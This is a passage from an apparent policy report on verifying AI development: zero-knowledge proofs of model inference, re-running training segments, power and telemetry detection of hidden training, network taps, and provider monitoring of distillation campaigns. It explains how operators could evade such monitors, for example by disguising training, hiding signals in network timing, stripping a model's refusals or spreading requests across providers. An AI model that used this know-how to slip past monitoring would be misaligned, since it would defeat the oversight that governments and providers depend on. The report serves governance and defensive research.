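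States that can make advanced chips have power that holding a key doesn't provide. Petrie and colleagues point out that such a state could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the mechanism. A state that imports all its chips couldn't do this, so even if each held one key out of seven, they would have the same vote but very different positions in a dispute. Monitoring factories would reveal such a departure, and other states could respond, but the signatures couldn't prevent it.

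Somebody also has to choose the key holders. For the root key, people apply to be officers, and the operator's own security staff maintain the list. A policy committee approves changes to the rules and any exceptions to them. This works for a technical task with many outside observers. For a chip authority, the power to appoint holders would give more control than any single key, because whoever could replace five holders would control the system without corrupting anyone.

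If the holders choose their own successors, five of the seven could expel the other two and replace them with allies. It would be safer to have separate bodies appoint the holders for fixed terms that end in different years. Changing the membership should also require more signatures than issuing an ordinary update. If it required six, any two holders could stop the other five from taking over, but they could also keep a failed member in place.

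## Cryptographic proofs of what a model computed

Even if seven institutions divide a signing key, they all still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need. It is a file that shows someone carried out a stated computation correctly and reveals nothing else about it. A developer could use one to show that a particular model gave a particular answer while keeping the model's weights secret. Anyone can check the file with public software on an ordinary computer.

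### Turning a model into sums

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products, so a layer with 4,096 inputs computes each output as a sum of 4,096 products. Before proving anything, the developer publishes a commitment to the weights. Proof systems use a kind of commitment that the developer can later open at a single point, proving one value calculated from the weights without handing over the weights.

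Proofs also need exact arithmetic. AI chips round their results at nearly every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change an answer slightly. Most proof systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first, which makes it somewhat less accurate. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converted Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The converted model's first choice for the next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. A company that uses such proofs has to serve the converted model, because a proof about the converted model wouldn't match the original's answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes proofs for models that companies serve in ordinary rounded arithmetic, but the full proofs so far are for small models, such as one with 0.6 billion parameters.

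### Catching a false total

The main tool is the sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 2 and 4, with weights 3 and 5. The true total is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26, and the developer wants to convince a verifier of this:

1. The developer draws a line through the weights, 3 + 2t, which equals 3 at t = 0 and 5 at t = 1. The line through the inputs is 2 + 2t.
2. The developer multiplies the two lines and sends the verifier the resulting curve, 6 + 10t + 4t². At t = 0 the curve equals the first product, 6, and at t = 1 the second, 20.
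3. The verifier checks that 6 + 20 = 26.
4. The verifier picks a random number, say 7, and calculates the height of the curve there: 6 + 70 + 196 = 272.
5. The developer opens the commitment at 7 to prove that the weight line has a height of 17 there. The verifier works out that the input line has a height of 16, and checks that 17 × 16 = 272.

A developer who claims a total of 27 has to send a different curve, such as 6 + 11t + 4t², because the heights at 0 and 1 must now add up to 27. This curve passes step 3, but at 7 it gives 279, while the two lines give 272. Two different curves of this kind meet at no more than two points, so the false claim goes undetected only if the verifier picks one of those points. The developer has to send the curve before learning which number the verifier picked. In Sable, the number is one of about 10^37 possibilities.

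Each round combines the products in pairs, which halves the number of terms left to sum. A sum of 4,096 products therefore takes 12 rounds, and a sum of a billion takes 30. The verifier handles one short curve per round, while the developer has to process every product.

The two sides don't need to exchange messages live, because the developer can calculate each "random" number from a fingerprint of everything sent so far. Changing a curve to suit the number would also change the number.

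Opening a commitment reveals a little about the weights. In the example, a second opening at another point would reveal both weights, because two points determine a line. Zero-knowledge systems prevent this by mixing random numbers into what the verifier sees. Sable doesn't yet do this, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of its proofs would be enough to reveal a model's weights. For now, it suits models whose weights are already public.

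### Lookup tables and layers

Some steps in a neural network, such as exponentials and square roots, are hard to write as sums of products. For these, the two sides agree on a table of inputs and correct outputs, and the developer proves that every pair used in the computation appears in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) used tables with 65,536 entries for each function. Division doesn't need its own table, because the developer can show that a ÷ b = c by proving that b × c = a.

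The proof must also connect the layers. In Wang's design, the developer commits to the output of each layer, and the proof for the next layer has to start from the same commitment. Otherwise the developer could give a correct proof for every layer while using unrelated data in each. The finished proof links the question, the committed weights and the answer.

### What proofs cost

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys the reported overhead and adds its own measurements of several systems. The table combines figures from that survey and Solberg's paper.

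| System | What it proves | Model size | Hardware | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass through the model for 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | One Nvidia A100 | 803 seconds |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | One A100 | 122–249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A trained model's test result on 512 tokens, main operations only | 13 billion | One A100 | 131 seconds |
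| Attestable (2026) | Inference | 31 billion | One H100 | 53 tokens a second |
| Sable (2026) | Inference on 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | The next token after 1,024 others | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | One H100 | About 111 tokens a second |

Proofs of inference have become much faster since 2024, but the rows can't be ranked fairly. Xia and colleagues warn that the systems in their survey differ in security level, number format and input length. The systems also prove different things. FlashProve, from Anthropic, hides the weights and Sable doesn't, but by default each FlashProve proof checks only one new token, while a Sable proof covers a whole reply. Attestable's figure comes from the company's own blog, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labelled its benchmarks alpha results.

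Reported times can differ even for the same system. Xia and colleagues ran a modified version of zkLLM's public code on an A100 with a 7-billion-parameter model. One layer took 47.8 seconds, which would mean about 25 minutes for the whole model. That is longer than zkLLM's developers reported for a model nearly twice as large.

Comparing a proof with the plain computation on the same machine is more informative. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. VeriLoRA's developers reported that proving a single fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Xia and colleagues measured this ratio at 5,000 to 11,000, depending on the length of the text, for a 7-billion-parameter model on an 80 GB A100.

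A 50-fold overhead is too expensive for every answer but affordable for a sample. If a company had to prove one answer in a thousand, its computing costs would rise by about 5%. Suppose it secretly used a different model for a tenth of its answers. The chance that 50 randomly chosen proofs would all miss this is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The company would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones to prove. Otherwise it could follow the rules only on those.

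### Why proving is slow and checking is fast

AI chips get their speed from arithmetic on 8- or 16-bit numbers. Proofs need 31- to 256-bit numbers, which the fastest parts of these chips mostly can't handle directly. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 TB of memory in total. It fits on an 80 GB chip only because the software handles one layer at a time. The software then has to encode and fingerprint most of this data for the commitments.

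The verifier receives only the short curves from each sumcheck and a limited number of opened values, so the work of checking grows much more slowly than the computation. Checking a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens still takes 19 seconds on one processor core, while the graphics card needed only about two seconds to compute those tokens. The proof is a 135 MB file. But the verifier needs neither the card nor the weights, and can check the proof years later.

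### Proofs about training

A frontier training run consists of very many steps like the one VeriLoRA proves. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites an estimate that proving a whole run with existing methods would take about 500,000 times as much work as the training. At that rate, proving the 29-day run from the earlier example would take nearly 40,000 years on the same chips.

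Regulators can avoid this by asking for proof of the result instead. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which the developer first commits to the finished weights and the auditor then chooses the test questions. The developer runs the test and proves the score. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't train the model on the questions. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took, and checking the proof takes less than half a second. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove.

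Such an audit gives much the same result as the enclave test that Schnabl and colleagues designed, without relying on a chip maker. But the developer sees the questions, so the auditor needs new ones for every audit. The proof also doesn't show how much computation the training took or what data the developer used.

Some rules concern the training itself. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that proofs of training could give regulators assurance under the EU's AI Act, but warns that they don't hide the training method, which is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would keep the method private and avoid proving every step. The developer would publish fingerprints of intermediate results throughout the run, and an auditor would choose some at random for proof. With 4,605 random checks in a step, the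 chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the values is at most 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20.

They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters and that a proof of concept would take about three years. Neither figure comes from a working system. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training in several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, so it can't yet be applied to many current frontier runs. They consider the riskiest missing piece to be a proof of backpropagation, the part of each training step that calculates how to adjust the weights.

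### Faster checks that prove less

For inference, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only a small part of the computation. The company commits to every intermediate value. The verifier picks one output at random and checks that it follows from the values used to compute it. The verifier then picks one of those values, checks it the same way, and continues back to the original input.

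Checking values along a path works better than checking unrelated values at random. In experiments, a substituted model was usually detectable only in the late layers, so a random check in an early layer would often find nothing wrong. The method takes milliseconds, while full proofs take minutes. It was tested on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

The method gains this speed by accepting a weaker guarantee. It is designed to detect a model that behaves very differently from the promised one. Anchuri and colleagues tried several more sophisticated ways of cheating, and none worked, but they have no proof that every other way would fail. Small differences can matter for safety rules. A copy of the model with its refusals removed might behave almost exactly like the original except on dangerous requests, and the guarantee may not cover it. The method also reveals some of the model's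 internal values, so it isn't zero-knowledge.

The scheme suits a regulator who can check often and impose a penalty, since repeated checks can catch a substitution that a single check would probably miss. Re-running some of the work or comparing fingerprints of intermediate values also takes little compute, but generally requires a verifier with access to the model.

### What a valid proof leaves out

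A proof shows only that a stated computation was carried out correctly, so a harmful answer can have a valid proof. If a model explains how to make a weapon, the proof confirms that the committed weights produced that explanation. Proving that a safety filter also ran wouldn't show that the filter made the right decision.

The statement may also cover less than a regulator assumes. Solberg points out that FlashProve doesn't check how the company chose among likely tokens, and that a reply the company cut short passes as a shorter reply. A hidden instruction from the company could change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, so the statement needs to cover everything the model received, including text the user never saw.

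A valid proof doesn't guarantee that the computation required a large model. Xia and colleagues cite research showing that a company can choose a large model's weights so that its computation reduces to that of a much smaller one, and the proof still passes. The number of parameters in a proved model is therefore poor evidence of how much computing the company used, which is a problem for an inspector trying to find out what a data centre's chips were doing.

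The most serious gap is undeclared work. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP, and a company with 100,000 H100s uses 60,000 of them for a permitted run. It could prove every step of that run while using the other 40,000 for a secret one, which would pass the limit after about 72 days. The proof would still be correct, because it covers only the declared run. The flexHEG proposal addresses this by having each chip account for all its time, but a proof made in software isn't tied to the hardware in this way.

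The declared run can also omit earlier training, since a developer could start from weights trained in an undeclared run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proof of where the starting weights came from to a later version of their design. Because a developer who supplies all the evidence could make up a consistent record of a run that never took place, the researchers would have auditors attach their own devices to the network cables between servers to record fingerprints of the data. These fingerprints connect the proof to physical events, but only at a site the auditors know about, and they don't cover traffic between chips inside a server.

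The easiest route for a determined violator is to leave the forbidden computation out of the declaration. Better proofs would not make this any harder, so inspectors would need some other way to find the chips and check how busy they were.

### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Proofs are much more useful when the company has to produce an answer that somebody else can see. A regulator could use them to make sure that a company doesn't pass a safety test with one model and then serve another:

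1. The company publishes a commitment to its model's weights.
2. The regulator tests the model, and the company proves that each answer came from the committed weights.
3. If the results are acceptable, the regulator approves that commitment.
4. Inspectors later use the service as ordinary customers and demand proofs for a random sample of the answers they received.

If the company changes the weights, for instance to remove a refusal that drives customers away, it can't produce valid proofs for the new answers under the old commitment, so it would have to submit the new version for approval. The regulator never holds the weights, so nobody can steal them from the regulator's computers.

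Such proofs can also be useful for open-weight models. Anyone with a copy of the original weights can compute Sable's commitment to them, so a cloud company that hosts a public model could prove to its customers that it hasn't removed the safeguards. The proof can't constrain someone who runs an altered copy at home and doesn't need to convince anyone.

Hardware attestation can provide much of the same assurance as a cryptographic proof with far less computation, and it is the sensible choice for a company that trusts its chip maker. Proofs are worth the extra computation when the verifier can't trust the hardware, such as when one government checks a model running on a rival's machines. Physical access to a server may let its owner forge an attestation report, but it doesn't help them forge a proof.

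Proofs also concentrate little power. They don't let a regulator stop a computation, and no manufacturer can invalidate them by revoking a certificate. A zero-knowledge proof needn't expose the company's weights or internal data. The regulator still decides which models to approve, but that power comes from the law requiring approval.

The verifier still has to trust the software. In the modified zkLLM code that Xia and colleagues tested, someone could change the weights and the check would still pass, because the code didn't tie the weights' values to the proof. Anthropic verified the mathematics behind FlashProve by computer, but only tested the programs that implement it. Anyone can look for such mistakes when the code is public, and governments that distrust each other can each write their own program to check the same proof.

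## Checking a data centre by re-running and measuring its work

Proving a whole training run cryptographically would take far more computation than the training itself, but an inspector can check a run by repeating small parts of it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments could use this method to check their own companies and each other. Later plans for inspecting data centres build on this idea. The operator keeps control of its chips, and inspectors check whether the chips did what the operator says they did.

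### Repeating parts of a training run

Shavit's scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip pauses the chip briefly and fingerprints the part of the model's weights in its memory. The operator stores the weights themselves.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of the run. It contains the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the full weights from points along the way, called checkpoints. The operator gives inspectors a commitment to this transcript.
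3. Inspectors examine a random sample of the operator's chips. They check the serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
4. The operator loads the transcript into a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the transcript matches the commitment and the fingerprints.
5. The cluster repeats random segments of the run. For each one it starts from a checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. It then tests the transcript against the rules, and inspectors learn only whether it passed.

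The first step needs firmware on the chip, so the scheme isn't purely external. The fingerprints tie the transcript to what the chips held in memory. Without them, an operator could hand over a genuine transcript of a different, harmless run. An owner might disable the firmware, but Shavit expects this to leave physical damage. Inspectors need to examine only a sample of the chips because a large run uses so many.

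Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could detect any run of 10^25 FLOP within a month, with 90% probability, among 10 million chips worldwide. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. But the number needed rises in proportion to the stock of chips and in inverse proportion to the size of the run. With Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips and a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same calculation gives more than 4,600 inspectors.

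### How many segments to repeat

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the cluster repeats k randomly chosen segments, the chance of picking at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 1% false and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Rarer falsehoods require more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing misreporting in 0.1% of records.

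The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the run, so checking takes a smaller share of the total computation as runs grow. Suppose the 29-day run on 100,000 H100s consists of 30,000 segments. Repeating 300 of them takes 1% of the original computation, which a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could do in another 29 days.

The formula holds only if the cluster detects every false segment it re-runs. If it misses half of them, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls to 78% (1 − 0.995^300), and it takes 600 checks to get back to 95%. Shavit identified reliable detection of false segments as the main unsolved problem. Researchers had already made false transcripts pass earlier versions of the test, and an operator hiding a forbidden run might be willing to spend more on the false transcript than on the run.

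Inspectors can keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, because the operator must commit to a transcript before learning which tests will be used. They can also require every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short number, so that an operator can't leave out earlier training by declaring only the last part of a run.

### Why an honest re-run gives a different answer

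A repeated computation rarely matches the original exactly because of rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but their results also depend on the order of addition, which varies with the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the chip is processing.

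*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion parameters answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose its highest-ranked token. When inspectors re-run training, they can allow small differences between the recalculated and recorded weights. They can also keep the segments they re-run short, because the differences grow with every step.

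Karvonen and colleagues distinguish rounding differences from real changes in a finished model's answers by controlling the randomness. A language model gives each possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. It generates these random numbers from a starting number, the seed, so an inspector who knows the seed can reproduce them. More than 98% of the tokens in the re-run then match the original answer.

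Where the company's token doesn't have the highest total in the inspector's re-run, the inspector measures the gap between its total and the highest one. Suppose the inspector's totals are 7.31 for "cat" and 7.30 for "dog", and the company's answer has "dog". A gap of 0.01 is probably due to rounding. If "dog" had a total of only 5.30, a different model or different settings would be a more likely explanation. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on several kinds of chip. Checking an answer takes less time than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

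In tests on models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, 300 tokens were enough to almost perfectly distinguish a model rounded to 4 bits from the original, with false alarms limited to 1%. Detecting coarser rounding of only the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. If the company also supplied compressed internal values, two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit version. The standard method missed the two smallest changes to the largest model when the company and the inspector used different chips, but detected them when both used the same chips.

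The researchers mostly tested faults and cost-cutting, not an operator determined to cheat. They did try one simple way of disguising a changed model, which defeated an older check but not theirs.

For safety rules, the harder case is again a company that removes a model's refusals, because doing so may change little except the answers to dangerous requests. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, 300 random re-runs have only a 3% chance of including any. Inspectors could improve their chances by selecting some answers by topic, but then somebody's software would have to search users' requests.

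### Work that the operator doesn't declare

Neither re-running nor cryptographic proofs cover a run that the operator leaves out. To close this gap at a known site, inspectors have to show that the declared work used nearly all the site's computing capacity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting.

Inspectors can check a data centre's declared work against its electricity use. Suppose they know only that the work should have drawn between 9 and 10 MW, and the meter shows 10. Up to 1 MW is then unexplained, which is enough to power 1,000 H100s and complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives a formula for this upper limit on hidden computation. According to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the limit becomes much tighter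 if inspectors can re-run the declared work. Re-running shows how much power the work needs, which inspectors can then compare with the meter reading.

### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

Network taps make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of a data centre. In the June 2026 design by Cankaya and colleagues, every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through a gateway that fingerprints all the traffic. The operator must keep the original data. Inspectors later pick fingerprints at random, and the operator must present the matching data in a secure facility, where a re-run can confirm that it came from the declared work.

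The design assumes that the operator will try to smuggle information out and that the inspectors will try to steal it. Spare fields in ordinary network messages, or variations in the messages' timing, could carry a hidden signal. The gateway evens out the timing and overwrites the spare fields with random numbers. Both sides contribute to these numbers, so neither can choose them. The inspectors receive only fingerprints, over an optical cable with a splitter that gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors get.

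This is still a design, so it has no measured accuracy or false-alarm rate. It also doesn't stop or detect the hidden run itself. A forbidden model could stay inside the building until the agreement collapsed, and its owner would then have a head start. Someone could also carry the weights out on a drive, so the site needs guards and searches. Cankaya and colleagues are working on further taps inside the cluster, which would record the data that chips exchange while they compute.

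### Telling training from other work

Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing something else, such as climate simulation. Three studies in 2026 made progress on this problem.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, to detect training. The readings are taken once a second, and none of them reveals the model or the data. Power is a useful clue because training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, as the chip must also work out how to adjust the weights. Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on 1,404 recordings from nine types of chip. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and improved the classifier in response.

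Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, because the operator's software could falsify the chip's own readings. They made five-second recordings of the current, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work. Training was easiest to recognise by the weight update, which doesn't happen when the chip only runs a model.

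In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* used a similar probe but trained its detector only on the declared work. The detector then flagged anything else.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | *Verifying Declared AI Workloads* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips tested | Nine types | One H200 | One H200 |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | At least 99.9% of hidden-training readings flagged |
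| Worst result against unfamiliar concealment | 43% detected | 48% detected, or 98% with an added rule | No failures with complete, honest reference recordings |
| False alarms | 3.06% of readings | None from the added rule on the data used to set it | One in 8.8 hours |
| What the operator can do | Disguise the work, but not falsify the readings | Disguise the work, but not touch the probe | Disguise the work, but not touch the probe |

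None of the three assumes an honest operator, but the first gives the operator less freedom. The classifier's accuracy doesn't help if someone who controls the machine can change the readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that checking an owner's own chips would require tamper-resistant readings, signed with a key in the hardware. Those readings would be exposed to the same physical attacks that threaten attestation. Their method suits a cloud company that wants to monitor its customers, because the customers don't control the hardware.

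Their lowest figure also comes from an extreme case, in which the operator had a copy of an earlier version of the classifier and used it to plan the disguise. When training ran on several chips, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, even with a form of concealment it had not been trained on. This is encouraging because a large run needs thousands of chips, but the tests used at most eight.

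Concealment also cut training speed by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. At those rates, a 29-day run would take 40 to 94 days, which gives inspectors more time to notice it and costs the violator more in electricity and chips. The rule Gargiulo and Kulp added checks for a short dip in power when the chip updates the weights. They tried only four kinds of disguise, so someone may find a way to hide that dip too.

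A false-alarm rate that is low for one chip becomes a serious problem across a data centre. With 100,000 chips, a 3.06% rate would flag about 3,000 of them at any moment, and one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for groups of chips that stay suspicious together for hours, and nobody has yet measured how well that works. The November figure of one alarm in 8.8 hours is also less certain than it looks, because more than eight of those hours were recorded on an idle chip and less than half an hour on a model answering requests.

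The November detector needed no examples of concealment, so a new method of hiding work is less likely to evade it. In a test with 188 short episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, it detected every one, typically within three seconds. But an alarm shows only that the work differs from what was declared, and the detector raised alarms almost constantly when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. A company that serves many models would have to declare and record each type of work.

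Those reference recordings are the weak point. When they left out a declared type of work, the detector usually raised constant alarms, which made the mistake obvious, but it could silently miss hidden training if the recordings themselves contained some training. Inspectors would therefore have to be present for the recordings and occasionally test the detector by running training themselves. They would also have to record on several days, because with references from a single session, the detector flagged 29% of the same honest work on other days.

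The same study applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to its own recordings. One detected all the training that ran alongside ordinary requests, but it also labelled every recording of a model reading its prompts as training. The other made few such mistakes but completely missed the best-hidden training run. Both had performed well on their original data, so a regulator can't assume that a classifier's published accuracy will hold at a different site.

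### Instruments, inspectors and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues combine these instruments with more traditional methods. They describe six layers of verification that could each in principle work alone: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power probes, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Any set of layers has to confirm that declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, that known sites do no undeclared work, and that no hidden sites exist.

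A violator will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If inspectors would find only 20% of hidden sites, the violator will use a hidden site, and better power probes at known sites won't help. Adding a whistleblower programme with an independent 50% chance of exposing the hidden site would raise the chance of detection to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

The sampling formula applies to people too. If a secret run needs 200 staff, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 staff it is 18%. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres. But a government could choose loyal people and watch them closely, and the number of staff will fall as AI systems do more of the work. To make reporting easier, Baker and colleagues suggest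 rewards, anonymous channels and regular private meetings between staff and inspectors. They don't recommend developing better lie detectors for these meetings, because governments could abuse them.

The human layers could start soon, but most of the technical ones need years of development. Putting a sensor on every chip would also mean making and installing millions of them. Using fewer, say one per rack, would leave larger errors. Baker and colleagues think external instruments are best suited to rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing would do little harm.

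Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar conclusion, assuming the violator is a well-resourced state. They call a data centre that rival states both trust "a tall order", and expect that the violator could fake simple power readings by slowing its training somewhat. Their main answer is to give inspectors more access. Inspectors can already count chips, install cameras and question employees. They can also read the operator's code while recording its power use, so that they know what the recording represents.

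Scher and Thiergart also propose a physical limit that requires no access to code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer text requests, which need little data, but couldn't exchange changes to the weights fast enough to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart warned that new training methods might weaken this limit, and that has started to happen. Participants in Covenant's 2026 run trained a model over ordinary internet connections, so the limit might have to be so low that it also slowed permitted work.

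Any of these layers will sometimes produce an ambiguous result. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then conduct a focused investigation, and request a temporary shutdown only if doubts remain. This makes false alarms tolerable if there are few enough to investigate.

### What inspectors could do with their access

An inspector with a probe and a trusted cluster can't stop a chip, withhold a licence or change a rule. If the inspector finds a violation, governments must decide how to respond. A corrupt inspectorate could therefore do much less damage than a corrupt group of key holders.

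Inspectors do gain power over information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and weights, so a probe that detects cheating could also help its owner steal a model. A probe that measures less often might reduce this risk. Their classifier worked nearly as well with 1/256 as many measurements, though they didn't test how much a thief could learn from those sparser recordings.

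Baker and colleagues add that taps and sensors could have hidden functions for spying or sabotage. They would use published designs and random inspections, which flexHEG also relies on, and would have both sides analyse the recordings on machines that can send out only a small amount of data, such as a pass or a fail.

No central authority has to own any of this equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear forces directly, and two rivals could inspect each other's data centres in the same way, using their own probes and experts. Neither would have to trust the other's instruments or an international agency. Countries without such expertise would depend on someone else's findings. Baker and colleagues think these countries could often rely on each rival's interest in exposing the other.

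Separate instruments make false accusations easier. A government that wanted to leave the agreement could falsely claim that its instruments had raised an alarm, and nobody else would have the recording to check. If each side received a copy of all the data, as the operator does in the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the accused could publish its copy and other governments could judge the evidence.

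## Shared monitoring by competing providers: the distillation campaigns

Companies that offer models as a service can monitor how customers use them, but each sees only the requests sent to its own models. In shared monitoring, also called federated monitoring, several providers keep their own records and exchange only selected signs of misuse, so no central monitor holds all the data. The best-documented test of the idea is a series of campaigns to copy American models.

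The campaigns used distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do it with another developer's model by asking it a huge number of questions and saving the answers. The competitor can acquire much of the model's ability this way without ever getting its weights.

### What the companies and agencies reported

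In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, an overall average of roughly 700 per account. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the developers used resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the copying with other customers' requests.

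A typical request, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, looked harmless. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same narrow request tens of thousands of times. Some accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests.

Other providers also found campaigns targeting their models. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that a single campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic identified, and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models they copied. Most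 important for shared monitoring, it found that the companies deliberately spread their requests over several providers and routes so that no provider would notice the whole campaign.

OpenAI described another campaign on 30 September. It began at a low level on 1 July, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. It had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign. The operators wanted the model's protected reasoning, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes as the model's internal record of working through a task.

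### How good is the evidence?

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations groundless and without legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral and common technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. The spokesperson said China would take countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, but was willing to discuss the subject.

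The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary practice, and Anthropic says so too. But Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent accounts and terms-of-service violations, which the ministry's reply didn't address.

The public evidence on who was responsible is uneven. Anthropic says it matched account data to particular DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot, but published no evidence. The advisory contains at least one mistake. It says that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but neither of the copied models had been released by then. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, though OpenAI publishes that model's weights,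 so anyone can run it without a false account. Several companies reported large campaigns, so their existence seems well established, but the details are less certain.

American developers argue that copying is a safety problem because a copy can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. For its November post *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI trained separate versions of one student model on two kinds of data. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the students that learned from a stronger model's complete reasoning generally scored higher on hacking tests than those that saw only summaries and final answers. This result supports hiding the reasoning, but it doesn't show that copies lack the original's safeguards. The earlier tests of GLM-5.2 did find few safeguards in one model from an accused company.

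### Six hundred requests and no alarm

Suppose ten providers each flag any user who sends 100 suspicious requests in a week. A user who sends 60 to each provider has sent 600 in total, six times the limit, but no provider flags them. Lowering every provider's limit to 50 would catch this user, but it would also flag honest users who sent 50 odd-looking requests to one provider and none to the rest. The two cases can be distinguished by the user's total across all providers, which no single provider has.

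The same problem arises with other kinds of misuse. In IT Brew (2025), Zohaib Ahmed, who runs a company that sells deepfake detection, interpreted an OpenAI report as showing that people switch to other models when one provider bans them.

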